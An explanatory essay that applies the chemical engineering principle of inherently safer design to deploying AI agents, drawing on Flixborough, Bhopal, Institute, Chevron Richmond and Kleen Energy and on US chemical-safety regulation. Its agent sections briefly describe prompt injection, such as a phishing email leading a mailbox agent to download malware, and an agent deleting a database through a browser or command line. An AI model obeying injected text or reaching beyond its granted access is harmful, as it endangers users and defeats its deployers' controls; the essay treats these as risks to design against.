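# Inherently safer design for deploying autonomous AI agents

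## Hazards, safeguards and AI agents

Inherently safer design is the chemical engineering principle of removing or reducing a hazard in a process before adding equipment and procedures to control it. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, set out the idea in a lecture in Widnes, England, on 14 December 1977. He published it in May 1978 under the lecture's title, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". The same reasoning can guide people who deploy AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools.

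A disaster three years earlier had prompted Kletz's article, according to *Trevor Kletz* in The Chemical Engineer. On 27 March 1974 staff at the Nypro works at Flixborough, in eastern England, found that one of the plant's six reactors was cracked and leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. They removed the reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary bypass pipe so that production could continue. According to the British safety regulator's account, HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, they made only limited calculations for the pipe, produced no drawing of it and never pressure-tested it once it was in place. The bypass ruptured on the afternoon of Saturday 1 June, and a cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room. NSPE, an American society of engineers, puts the release at 40 tons, while *Safety under scrutiny*,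 by Jenson, Lawford and colleagues, gives 10 to 15 tonnes.

Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, identify the poor engineering of the bypass as the principal cause. They add that the explosion would have done much less harm with a smaller quantity of cyclohexane, with the liquid kept below the temperature at which it boils in the open air, or with a more distant control room. The large quantity was a result of the chemistry. According to IChemE, the British institution of chemical engineers, the process was inefficient and had to recycle a great deal of unreacted material.

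According to NSPE, process safety before 1977 meant controlling hazards through better procedures, more automatic shutdown systems and better emergency response. Kletz asked whether plants needed so much dangerous material in the first place. He thought good design and operation could control large inventories of it where they were essential, but he objected that nobody had chosen to have them. "We have accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design," he wrote, in a passage the process safety engineer Dennis Hendershot quotes in Chemical Engineering Progress (2012).

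### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a property of a material, system or arrangement that could cause harm, whether or not it ever does. Chlorine's toxicity when inhaled is one example. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A cylinder of chlorine is as hazardous in a locked store as on the back of a lorry, but the lock reduces the risk.

A waterworks that fits a better valve to its chlorine tank lowers the risk of a leak, but the hazard remains. Switching to bleach removes the tank of chlorine gas. However, Santo, Rose and colleagues warn in *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023) that the bleach factory may then need more chlorine, which would move the danger to another town. Reducing one hazard in a way that creates or enlarges another is called risk shifting.

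### How an agent works

An AI agent combines a language model with tools, credentials and an objective. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, for example to search a file or send an email. A credential is a key, token or password that gives its holder access to a system.

These parts work in a loop. A controlling program gives the model the objective and a list of tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as which file to search and for what. The program carries out the request, using the credential if the other system requires one, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then chooses another action. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, describes the same pattern in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* as repeated calls to a model,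 with the output of earlier calls directing later ones.

Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, gives an example from Anthropic, the AI company where he is deputy chief information security officer. His team built an agent to help engineers woken by a security incident at two in the morning. It could read production logs, open a channel and post messages in the workplace chat service Slack, and draft a report afterwards. It could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The worst outcome the team could construct was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted chat channel.

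Clinton's team was estimating what a chemical engineer would call the hazard inventory. In a plant, this is the quantity of dangerous material on site, so the equivalent for an agent is everything it could damage, disclose or spend with its access. The model only produces text and the surrounding software carries out the actions, so the people who set up that software determine the size of the inventory, though not always deliberately. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that agents reach resources through access controls that engineers built for people and ordinary services. A deployer who gives an agent an employee's login accepts the hazard inventory that comes with that employee's access, which is very close to what Kletz complained about.

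In a prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware. Clinton reports that the success rate of such attacks keeps falling but is not zero.

### Four strategies for reducing a hazard

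Engineers usually group ways to make a process inherently safer into four strategies. Most of the chemical examples below come from Hendershot's (2004) survey in *Inherently Safer Design*.

Minimising means having less of the hazard. A European company used to store many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, between the process that made it and the process that consumed it. It then built a unit that makes phosgene on demand and feeds it straight into the second process, with no storage. Edwards (2022) points out in *Words from the Wise* that the plant at Bhopal, where a gas release killed many thousands of people, stored a large quantity of a dangerous intermediate without needing to. Similarly, an agent that answers a question about one customer's order needs that customer's record, not the whole database.

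Substitution means using something less hazardous. A municipal swimming pool can disinfect its water with a solid chlorinating agent instead of cylinders of chlorine gas. A company that wants an agent to file invoices may find that a fixed script is enough, and the wording of an invoice cannot make the script do something else.

Moderating a hazard means using it in a milder form. One plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28 per cent solution in water, which cut the distance a hazardous cloud could travel after a leak by up to tenfold, depending on the weather and the leak. The equivalent for an email agent is permission to write drafts but not send them, which Clinton recommends as a default when the agent also reads web search results.

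Simplifying means removing needless complexity. Santo and colleagues describe a plant that reinstalled relief valves backwards after maintenance because the inlet and outlet flanges were identical. The plant then changed the flanges so that the valves fit only one way. Similarly, a database tool can always operate on a test copy and have no field for the database's name, so the agent can't enter the wrong one.

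### Four tiers of control

Some hazard nearly always remains after this, often because the dangerous property is also the useful one. Petrol is useful because it burns, and most people who want an agent want one that can change things. Engineers therefore add safeguards, and they sort every measure into one of four tiers by how it works. The table gives pressures in pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure.

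| Tier | How it works | In a plant | For an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | The hazard is absent or much smaller | Water-based paint in place of a flammable solvent-based one | No payment tool, and no credential for the payment system |
| Passive | It works by its mere presence | A vessel that withstands 200, around a reaction that can reach 120 at worst | An isolated temporary computer with no route to other systems |
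| Active | It detects a problem and responds | A level switch that shuts the feed valve before a tank overflows | A classifier that scans incoming text for injected instructions and halts the agent |
| Procedural | People follow rules | An operator who cuts the feeds and cools the reactor if it passes 75°C | An employee who reads and approves each outgoing email |

Hendershot considers this the usual order of reliability, from inherent (most reliable) to procedural (least), though he allows for exceptions. The order tends to hold because the level switch protects the tank only if the sensor, wiring and valve all work when needed, and the operator must both know the rule and notice the temperature.

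The boundaries between these categories are less clear than in the table. Santo and colleagues classify blast walls as moderation, although a blast wall leaves the explosive in place and is passive by the definition above. Hendershot writes that it does not much matter whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is called inherent or passive, if the design is good. His 2012 article gives a criterion that is more useful than the labels: in an inherently safer design, the reduction in hazard is so basic that it "cannot be changed or defeated without changing the process".

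An agent with no access to the payment system passes that test, because no email it reads can give it access. An approval step does not pass, because it can fail when reviewers are busy, even if nothing in the deployment has changed. Some measures that look inherent also fail the test. Clinton advises companies that fear losing a production database to remove the delete action from the agent's list of tools, since the agent cannot use a tool it does not have. He adds, however, that an agent with an engineer's browser or command line could delete the same resource that way. Eliminating the deletion hazard requires removing every such route as well.

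Hendershot cautions that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, flammable hydrocarbons or sulphur dioxide. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons, which removed the fire and poisoning hazards but turned out decades later to damage the environment. Similarly, removing an agent's ability to send email eliminates one way of disclosing data but doesn't prevent the agent from overwriting files. A claim that a deployment is "safer by design" therefore needs to specify the hazard.

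Removing one hazard does not justify reducing the safeguards against the rest. *Safe Design*, an essay by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, draws this lesson from the Titanic, whose watertight compartments did not justify carrying too few lifeboats.

### From engineering to computing

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 such principles from the literature and grouped them as inherently safe design, safety reserves (such as extra strength beyond the expected load), safe fail (a system that breaks down harmlessly) and procedural safeguards. They argued that the difference between risk and uncertainty explains much of why these methods work. An engineer who knows that a valve sticks once in a thousand uses is dealing with a risk. Uncertainty covers the chance that the figure is wrong, or that something nobody has thought of will fail instead. *Safety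 Engineering*, an encyclopedia article, explains that many safety measures guard against those unknown failures. Removing a hazard has a particular advantage here, because it doesn't depend on an accurate failure rate. Möller and Hansson were writing about engineering in general, before there was much reason to consider equipment that chooses its own next action.

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied the four groups to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). For inherently safe design, he proposed models that people can interpret and that rely on causes instead of coincidences in the data; for safety reserves, training objectives that go beyond average accuracy; for safe fail, passing difficult or rare cases to a person; and for procedural safeguards, user-experience design and open data. He was considering systems that make predictions, not ones that hold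 credentials or act through tools. His mapping therefore covers the quality of the model but not what the model is connected to, and even a perfectly interpretable agent is a large hazard if it has the password to the payroll system.

OWASP approached the problem from computer security, where the old rule of least privilege gives a person or program only the access the job requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the rule to agents by tying access to the current task, so that access changes with the task. OWASP's concern is wider than access. Its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications included "excessive agency", which it traced to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) shows that this risk rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition.

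In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list of ten risks for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list and illustrated most of the risks with an incident or exploit. According to the security company HUMAN Security, in *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), two design principles precede the risks. One is strong observability, or being able to see what agents do and why. The other is "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than the business problem justifies. ThreatLocker, another security company, stresses the case where autonomy adds no value, which brings the principle close to substitution.

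Least agency is computing's closest equivalent to Kletz's question, but it does not rank safeguards in the order they should be tried. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, recommends strict tool scopes, sandboxing and approval of each action together in one line of a slide. A chemical engineer would class these as inherent, passive and procedural measures respectively, and would not treat them as interchangeable. The principle also includes no quantity for comparing designs, such as the tonnes of cyclohexane in a chemical plant, and no warning about risk shifting.

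Hendershot has designers ask, in order, whether a redesign can eliminate the hazard, whether it can reduce the possible damage, whether it brings new hazards, and what passive, active and procedural safeguards the remaining hazards need. Someone deploying an agent can begin by listing everything it can reach and removing what the task does not need. They can then consider whether something less dangerous could replace the agent or one of its tools. Next, they can take abilities that are tolerable alone but dangerous together, such as reading private files and writing to strangers, and divide them between separate agents. They then limit and simplify the actions that are left. Classifiers and human approval are used to address the remaining risk. Layer of protection analysis, which process engineers use to estimate how often an accident will get past every safeguard, can show how much these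 safeguards would need to reduce that risk.

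## What chemical accident investigations found about design and procedure

Hendershot's ranking of controls, which puts inherent measures first and procedures last, is a judgement that engineers formed largely by studying accidents. In each of the four accidents below, somebody could have removed or reduced a hazard but relied on safeguards or procedures instead. Removing or reducing the hazard would have had drawbacks too, and in some cases would have moved the danger to other people.

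### Bhopal, 1984

Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal, in central India, made carbamate pesticides. One ingredient was methyl isocyanate, a volatile liquid that is toxic to breathe and gives off heat when mixed with water. The plant was storing a large quantity of the liquid although it was not making any at the time, according to *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a National Research Council study by a committee of process safety and policy experts.

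On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank and began to react with the contents. Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, but staff had moved the tank's cooling equipment to another part of the site. The vapour then reached a scrubber, which neutralises gas with a caustic liquid, but the scrubber was not running. The liquid was warm the next morning, so it may have destroyed a little of the gas. A flare tower should have burned the rest, but it was out of service because of a corroded pipe. The last safeguard, a water curtain, was also corroded and was too small for a release this large. More than 40 tons escaped. Nearly 3,800 people died immediately, and estimates of how many others suffered illness, disability or early death run as high as 200,000.

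The committee links these failures to how the company ran the plant. The company had cut staff, maintained equipment badly and failed to act on safety problems that inspections had found. The safeguards at Bhopal were not independent, because the same managers neglected all of them. If three safeguards each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing all three is one in a trillion only if they fail independently.

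Refrigeration is an active protection if the liquid stays cold only while a machine is running. Engineers often count refrigeration as moderation, one of the four inherently safer strategies, but at Bhopal it failed Hendershot's test because staff could remove it without changing the process.

The most direct design change was to hold less methyl isocyanate. DuPont later designed a process that contains only a few pounds of it at any moment. The company had been buying the chemical from Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, until restrictions on transport followed the disaster. In 1985 it began making its own at La Porte, Texas, by a reaction that produces the chemical as a gas, along with water. Because the water would react with the gas, DuPont feeds the mixture almost immediately into the reaction that uses it up. That process came too late for Bhopal, and its product is less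 pure. However, Union Carbide needed no new chemistry to run down the stock at Bhopal while the plant was not making more, although doing so would have given it less freedom to choose when to make pesticide.

Substitution was also possible, at least for one product. From 1961 to 1977 Union Carbide made the pesticide carbaryl at Institute without methyl isocyanate. It switched to a process that used the chemical in 1978 because the older one was highly corrosive, produced a lot of waste and had a lower yield (86 per cent against 92), and because the company was under pressure from new American environmental laws to pollute less. The National Research Council committee thinks the switch may have reduced the overall risk, depending on how much harm the pollution was doing. Going back to the older process would therefore have removed the chemical that killed people at Bhopal, but brought back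 pollution that harmed people more slowly.

### Institute, 2008

The Institute plant was similar in design to the Bhopal plant. By 2008 it belonged to Bayer CropScience, and it was the only site in the United States that stored methyl isocyanate in large quantities. Its storage limit was 200,000 pounds, about ten days' normal use.

On 28 August 2008, operators were restarting a unit that made another pesticide, methomyl, after a long maintenance shutdown. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's preliminary account to Congress (2009), the heater on the unit's methomyl waste treatment vessel was too small. An interlock, which is an automatic device that prevents an unsafe step, was supposed to block the flow of methomyl until the vessel was hot enough. Operators routinely bypassed the interlock because of the heater, and Bayer's managers and engineers knew that they did.

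The operators also had not filled the vessel with heated solvent first that night, as the start-up procedure required. They had too little training on a new computer control system, and they worked shifts of at least 12 hours, sometimes seven days a week. Concentrated methomyl built up in the vessel, overheated and decomposed violently. The explosion killed two operators and threw the 5,000-pound vessel as far as 50 feet through pipes and equipment.

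Poor design had turned the interlock from an active safeguard into a procedural one. Once bypassing it was normal, only the operators' care kept methomyl out of a cold vessel, and they were tired and using unfamiliar controls. A larger heater would have removed the reason for the bypass, but it would have required some new equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion* (2011) recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses specifically consider that people might bypass a safeguard on purpose.

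The accident could have been far worse. A tank containing 13,800 pounds of methyl isocyanate stood about 80 feet from the vessel, though it had no part in causing the explosion. Debris hit the blast blanket around the tank, and the blanket, a passive safeguard, held. The investigators concluded that debris on a different path could have broken a vent pipe and released the gas. The tank was there because Bayer made methomyl some distance from the methyl isocyanate unit, so staff pumped the next day's supply to it through 2,500 feet of pipe every night.

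A year later Bayer announced a $25 million project to cut the maximum stock by 80 per cent, to 40,000 pounds, and strengthen the remaining safeguards. According to ISHN's *Bayer vows to reduce inventory of MIC at Institute, W.Va., site* (2009), the company planned to stop making two of the pesticides and end bulk storage above ground. The new maximum of 20 tons was still about half of what escaped at Bhopal.

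The smaller stock had the disadvantage of causing more shutdowns and start-ups, because the methyl isocyanate unit has to stop when storage is full and the pesticide units have to stop when it is empty. Accidents are most likely during shutdowns and start-ups, and the 2008 explosion happened during one. The National Research Council committee found no sign that Bayer had compared this risk with the risk of storing more before it settled on 40,000 pounds instead of, say, 30,000 or 60,000. An earlier owner, Rhône-Poulenc, had faced a similar choice around 1990, when it considered giving each of four pesticide lines its own small methyl isocyanate generator. Each line would have held less, but an accident could have happened in four times as many places, and the company decided against it.

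Bayer and its predecessors also considered four other ways to make the chemical.

| Process | In its favour | Against it at Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Existing (Union Carbide) | Very pure product; equipment and approvals already in place | Uses phosgene; relies on a large stock |
| DuPont | Can use the gas as soon as it forms | Impure at start-up; Institute's pesticide units needed liquid |
| Cyanate | No phosgene | About 1.5 kg of solid waste per kg of product; many small reactors that could leak |
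| Bayer's German process | No chlorine or phosgene; little waste | One ingredient not readily available in the United States; doubts about purity |
| Enichem | Could avoid phosgene | Tested only at under 5 per cent of Institute's scale; doubts about purity |

Purity mattered for safety as well as for sales. The Institute plant used methyl isocyanate to make aldicarb, a pesticide that is highly toxic if swallowed, inhaled or touched. The company coated the granules to keep dust down, but impurities could spoil the coating. A process that was safer for the plant's neighbours but made less pure aldicarb might therefore have exposed the people who handled the pesticide to more dust. The National Research Council committee, which included Hendershot, an advocate of inherently safer design, concluded that none of the processes was the best on every cost and every benefit.

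The companies' own comparison was biased towards the existing process. They considered whether a change would need new equipment, research and a fresh approval from the pesticide regulator, none of which the existing process needed. They did not consider how much methyl isocyanate each process would store, or the risk of a release into the community. Most safety decisions at Institute over the years added protection to the process without changing it. Production of methyl isocyanate ended in 2011, after the regulator had cancelled aldicarb's registration and local residents had gone to court.

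### Chevron Richmond, 2012

On 6 August 2012 a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. It carried light gas oil, a part of crude oil, at about 340°C, roughly the temperature at which the oil catches fire without a spark. The escaping oil formed a vapour cloud that engulfed 19 employees before it ignited. All 19 survived, including a firefighter who escaped through the flames. About 15,000 local people sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

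Corrosion had thinned the pipe that ruptured at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) explains that sulphur compounds in hot oil attack steel, and that carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as carbon steel with more. Older refineries probably contain both kinds. The only dependable way to find the weak sections is to test or measure every section of pipe, usually during a shutdown and with the insulation removed.

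Chevron monitored this line at 19 fixed points, none of them on the 52-inch length that failed. In 2002 an inspector measured that length and found that its wall had lost about a third of its thickness. Managers praised the work as "a save". But the reading did not come from one of the fixed points, so under company guidelines it went into a notes field instead of the main inspection data that planners relied on. Nobody measured that length again. By the time it burst, the wall near the break had lost 90 per cent of its thickness.

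The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013), an interim report, lists at least six recommendations from Chevron's own staff, over ten years, to inspect the line more thoroughly or replace it with better steel. The people planning the 2007 and 2011 shutdowns refused to replace this section because the inspection data indicated that it would last until the next shutdown, but those data missed the fastest-corroding steel. In 2009 the company's corrosion experts recommended measuring every component of such lines. The refinery's reliability staff considered that programme too ambitious for their budget, so they proposed new pipe instead. The planners refused, and the full inspection never took place either.

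Conditions had also changed since engineers chose carbon steel. In 1991 the refinery shut down equipment that removed hydrogen sulphide, the most corrosive of the sulphur compounds, from this stream. The sulphur content of its crude oil rose by nearly 85 per cent between 1984 and 2012, and the line ran hotter. Chevron never properly reviewed how these changes would affect the pipe. The section that burst had lost a third of its wall thickness in its first 26 years and another 57 per cent of the original thickness in the next ten, more than four times the earlier rate.

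Chevron could have replaced the pipe with steel containing 9 per cent chromium, which corrodes about nine times more slowly at that temperature and does not vary unpredictably from one length to the next. Its guidelines for new construction already recommended this steel, and the refinery had installed it on another part of the same line in 2007. The change would mainly have required money and work during a shutdown that was going to happen anyway. Stainless steel would have resisted this kind of corrosion even better, and the investigators criticised Chevron for rebuilding with 9 per cent chromium after the fire without a documented comparison of the options.

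The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called better steel inherently safer because it eliminates the variation in corrosion and makes inspection much simpler. Some engineers would call it a passive safeguard, because it would not have made the oil less flammable. A refinery has to hold hot oil, so the choice in Richmond was how to contain it.

The procedures for dealing with a leak also failed. The pipe dripped before it burst, and managers kept the unit running while firefighters pulled off insulation to find the hole. Some firefighters believed the line was at about 54°C. The tip of one of their poles matches an apparent puncture in the pipe. Chevron gave every employee the authority to stop unsafe work. Several people present were uneasy, and some recommended a shutdown, but they left the decision to the managers and no one formally used that authority. The investigators cite a study of 2,600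 workers, mainly in oil and gas services, who stepped in on only 39 per cent of the unsafe acts they saw.

### Kleen Energy, 2010

Kleen Energy was a gas-fired power station under construction in Middletown, Connecticut. On 7 February 2010, workers were clearing debris from its new fuel pipes by blowing natural gas through them at high pressure and venting it outdoors near the building. The gas ignited and exploded, killing six workers and injuring about 50 people.

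The crew relied on procedure for protection. On a building site full of people and equipment, they had to keep every flame, spark and hot surface away from a large cloud of gas until it dispersed, and missing one could ignite the gas.

Compressed air cleans pipes in the same way, because the speed of the flow carries the debris out. Air would have required compressors and some planning, whereas the gas was already on site and under pressure. High-pressure air is loud and can throw debris hard enough to injure someone, so the crew would still have needed to keep people away from the open end of the pipe, but air can't explode. This is the clearest of the four cases for substitution, because the flammability that killed people wasn't needed to clean the pipes.

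### What counts of safety measures can and cannot show

*An analysis of CSB investigation reports concerning the hierarchy of controls* (Amyotte, Macdonald and Khan, 2011) reviewed 63 reports, studies and bulletins from the US Chemical Safety Board and found more than 200 examples of safety measures. It classed 36 per cent of them as inherent, 8 per cent as passive, 14 per cent as active and 42 per cent as procedural. The inherent examples were split almost evenly between minimising, substituting, moderating and simplifying.

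Amyotte and Khan (2018), in *CSB Investigation Reports and the Hierarchy of Controls*, repeated the analysis with 25 reports from investigations between December 2009 and May 2016. They found that procedural measures were again the most common and that the agency was giving inherent safety more recognition than before.

These figures count measures that the documents mentioned, so they do not show that procedures fail most often or that investigators trust them most. *Presentation to the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board* (Amyotte, 2013) describes the examples as both "actual and potential". The same total can therefore include a blast blanket that worked, an interlock that operators bypassed and a training course that investigators recommended afterwards. The inspections that Chevron's refinery carried out and the steel it did not buy for the pipe that burst could each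 add one example.

The mix of measures may also depend on who is investigating. Behm and Powell (2014), in *SH&E Problem Solving*, examined 249 investigations of workplace incidents, such as falls, cuts and strains, from seven organisations. Nearly 88 per cent of the investigations recommended an administrative control, such as training or a new work procedure. In the later of the two periods they studied, only about 20 per cent recommended eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer or adding an engineered safeguard. These shares of investigations are not directly comparable with Amyotte's shares of examples, and the incidents were mostly much smaller. Behm and Powell did not check whether the recommendations were feasible or carried out. They cite Kletz's explanation that investigators who work close to the job mostly want to correct the immediate fault and get the plant running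 again.

A collection of accident reports makes procedures look less reliable than they are, whoever writes the reports, because it leaves out the times the procedures worked. Suppose operators follow a start-up procedure 100,000 times and make a dangerous mistake in ten of them. Investigators will study those ten, correctly find that the procedure failed each time, and have no reason to write about the other 99,990.

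Investigations miss the successes of design for the same reason. DuPont's process at La Porte cannot release 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, so there will never be such a release there to investigate. Investigations also miss the accidents that a design change would have caused. We can say with some confidence that a smaller stock at Bhopal would have saved lives that night, but it is much harder to say how many people would have died during extra start-ups if every such plant had kept a smaller stock.

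Case studies can show how a particular control failed, which is often enough to judge whether it would fail again in similar circumstances. Measuring whether design works better than procedure would require accident rates from comparable plants with and without the safer design, and case studies can't supply those rates.

### Conditions that favour design

Safer design has the greatest advantage over procedure when the harm is rare but very large. People improve a procedure by seeing it go wrong, and a plant that has a disaster once in several decades gives them almost no chance to do so. Estimates of the failure rate are also least reliable for such events. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that a set of safeguards will fail only once in a million years, but accepts a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is once in a thousand years. The weighted average is about once in 10,000 years,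 a hundred times the rate the engineer thinks most likely. Reducing the stock of a hazardous chemical limits the worst possible release whichever rate is right. Similarly, if an AI agent has gone six months without deleting a database, six months is too short to show how often such a rare event will happen.

The safeguards at Bhopal shared a cause of failure, because the same overstretched staff maintained them. Another safety device would probably not have helped much if those staff had also been responsible for it. A smaller tank would have depended much less on their work, since neglect cannot increase the amount of liquid in it. Two reviewers of an AI agent's actions share a similar weakness if both rely on the agent's own summary of what it is about to do.

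Time pressure makes procedures less reliable when they are needed. At Institute, the operators were restarting a unit on long shifts, and at Richmond, the firefighters were working around a leak while the refinery kept running. In both places, people had a written rule or formal permission that would have prevented the harm if they had used it. Engineers can make design decisions months earlier, when they have time to check them and can stop to think with little disruption.

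Finally, design is usually the best option when the product does not need the hazard. Power stations can clean their pipes without blowing flammable gas across a building site. The process the Bhopal plant had chosen for making pesticides required methyl isocyanate, but the plant did not need to keep tons of it in a tank. This condition is usually the easiest to check, since it only requires asking what the job would lose without the hazard. An agent can do its job without most of the access an employee's login provides.

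### Conditions that favour procedure

When harms are frequent, small and well measured, the argument from uncertainty is much weaker and a company can compare costs. The National Research Council committee gives the example of an accident that would cost $50 million and has a 3 per cent chance of happening each year, for an expected cost of $1.5 million a year. A measure that halves the chance is worth up to $750,000 a year. If training achieves that for $100,000 and a redesign for $2 million, training is the better purchase. The committee adds that a company making this comparison will tend to leave out harm to people outside the site, so the comparison is fair only if someone includes it.

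Procedure can also be the better choice when a safer design would replace one harm with a worse one. This could have happened at Institute, where a design change might have exposed people handling the pesticide to dust, created more solid waste or required more frequent start-ups. None of these is obviously as bad as a cloud of methyl isocyanate, but an engineer would have to estimate them before claiming that a change reduced the overall risk and not just the risk from the tank.

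Redesign is harder to justify at existing plants than at new ones. It costs least before construction, and carbamate pesticides were near the end of their commercial life when Bayer was considering new processes for them. A good procedure can take effect almost immediately. After the Richmond fire, Chevron adopted a rule requiring staff to shut the unit down if a similar leak occurred. Had the rule existed in 2012, it would probably have kept the 19 employees out of the vapour cloud, even with the corroded pipe still there. The rule is also easier to follow than the authority to stop work was to use, because nobody has to overrule a manager.

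The four cases do not support using design alone, either. Amyotte, who describes himself as a strong proponent of inherent safety, told the public meeting on the Chevron fire that inherent safety is not "a cure for all ills" and that procedures remain useful. Carbon steel was a reasonable choice for the Richmond pipe while other equipment was removing the hydrogen sulphide. It became a bad one because the refinery changed the process without reviewing the effect on the pipe. Such a review, called management of change, is a procedure. Similarly, someone who removes the payment tool from an agent needs a rule about who may put it back and what they must check first.

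## Whether requiring safer design has reduced accidents

The closest thing to a comparison of plants with and without safer design comes from a long dispute over regulation in the United States. A few states and counties require dangerous plants to look for safer alternatives, but most do not. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has compared accident records from some of these places. It imposed a similar requirement nationally in 2017, repealed it in 2019, brought back a stronger version in 2024 and proposed removing most of it in February 2026.

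### What the rules require

EPA's Risk Management Program covers about 11,500 sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. Their owners must assess the hazards, plan for emergencies and report serious accidents. The dispute is about an additional duty, the safer technology and alternatives analysis, in which a plant considers inherent, passive, active and procedural ways to make a release less likely or less harmful.

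| Rule | Plants covered | Must they analyse safer options? | Must they adopt any? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, extended in 2008 | About 80 plants with very hazardous substances | Yes | No |
| Contra Costa County, California, 1999 | Refineries and large chemical plants | Yes | Where feasible |
| California refineries, 2017 | All refineries in the state | Yes | Where feasible |
| EPA, 2017 (repealed 2019) | Refineries, chemical and paper manufacturers | Yes | No |
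| EPA, 2024 | Refineries and chemical manufacturers | Yes | At least one measure, at 662 plants |
| EPA, 2026 proposal | New processes in the program's strictest tier | Yes | No |

A New Jersey plant that studies a safer process and rejects it has complied with the law. Even the 2024 rule does not require inherently safer design. It requires 662 plants to adopt a passive measure, an inherently safer one, or a combination of active and procedural measures that protects equally well, so a new blast wall could be enough. Accident records under most of these rules can therefore show only whether making companies consider safer design reduces accidents. Such a rule could fail even if safer design works well, because companies could do the analysis and change nothing.

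The 2024 rule is still in force, but most of its duties do not begin until 10 May 2027. States and industry groups have challenged it in court, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, an article by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, reported in August that the comment period on EPA's proposed revisions had closed and that a final rule was expected later in the year. None appears to have been issued by early December.

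### What the accident records show

EPA's 2019 analysis covered accidents from 2008 to 2016 in New Jersey and in Massachusetts, where the law makes companies plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. The agency's later proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2022), describes the results. Plants in the two states reported accidents more often than plants nationally. The rate per plant fell by about 2 per cent a year in New Jersey and 3 per cent in Massachusetts, against 3.3 per cent nationally, and accidents in New Jersey did not become less severe. The agency concluded that the state programmes had not reduced accidents. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019), it repealed the national duty and chose to focus on making poor performers comply with the existing rules.

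In 2022, EPA accepted three objections that New Jersey's environmental regulator had raised to the analysis. The analysis included every kind of plant, although EPA wanted to regulate only some industries. Safer design is one of many influences on accidents, so a disappointing trend does not show that it failed. Finally, a state with stricter reporting may record a larger share of its accidents.

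There were also very few accidents to analyse. New Jersey had two accidents at 86 plants in 2008 and two at 80 plants in 2016, and between zero and four in any year. Its refineries and chemical manufacturers had between zero and two a year. If a group like this averages one accident a year, chance alone will put its nine-year total between four and 15 about 95 per cent of the time. A rule that halved the accident rate would still leave the total within that range about two times in three. The 2019 analysis could therefore easily have missed a large benefit, though it gives no reason to think there was one.

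The comparison also had no real "before" period, since New Jersey extended its duty to all the plants in its programme in the year the data begin. The data end before California's refinery rule took effect, and Contra Costa County has only a few covered plants. In *Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), state attorneys general list recent accidents as evidence that the national rule should stay. Two were 2025 fires at Californian refineries, in Martinez and El Segundo, that already had to analyse safer options. These fires are poor evidence that a similar national rule would work, though they do not show that California's rule failed, because nobody knows how many fires there would have been without it.

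By 2026 EPA agreed that the state and county data were too limited, and its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes the effectiveness of such rules in New Jersey and Contra Costa County as difficult to assess. The agency's last two positions therefore differ mainly over what to do without adequate data. In 2022 it relied on investigators' views, case studies and its own technical judgement, whereas in 2026 it argued against imposing large costs on whole industries without data showing a benefit.

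It also argued that most plants were already doing well. Reported accidents across the program fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Among the 662 plants that would have to adopt a measure, they fell from 50 to 35, and at least 72 per cent of those plants had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023. But the 662 plants are about 6 per cent of all registered sites and had 43 per cent of the accidents in 2023, which can support the opposite case. That share is high partly because of how the group is defined, since a refinery or chemical plant can qualify by having had a recent accident.

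### Whether the benefits could cover the cost

The proposal's main economic argument is a break-even calculation. EPA estimates that adopting the required measures would cost $168.7 million a year, or about $255,000 for each of the 662 plants. From 2014 to 2023, accidents at those plants did an average of $277.57 million of damage a year. The measures can pay for themselves only if they prevent enough of that damage:

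required reduction = annual cost ÷ annual accident damage = 168.7 ÷ 277.57 ≈ 61%

The agency rounds this to at least 60 per cent. With the cost of the analyses that plants must do first, the total rises to $208.9 million and the required reduction to 75 per cent. The agency knows of no data suggesting that the measures would prevent even half the damage.

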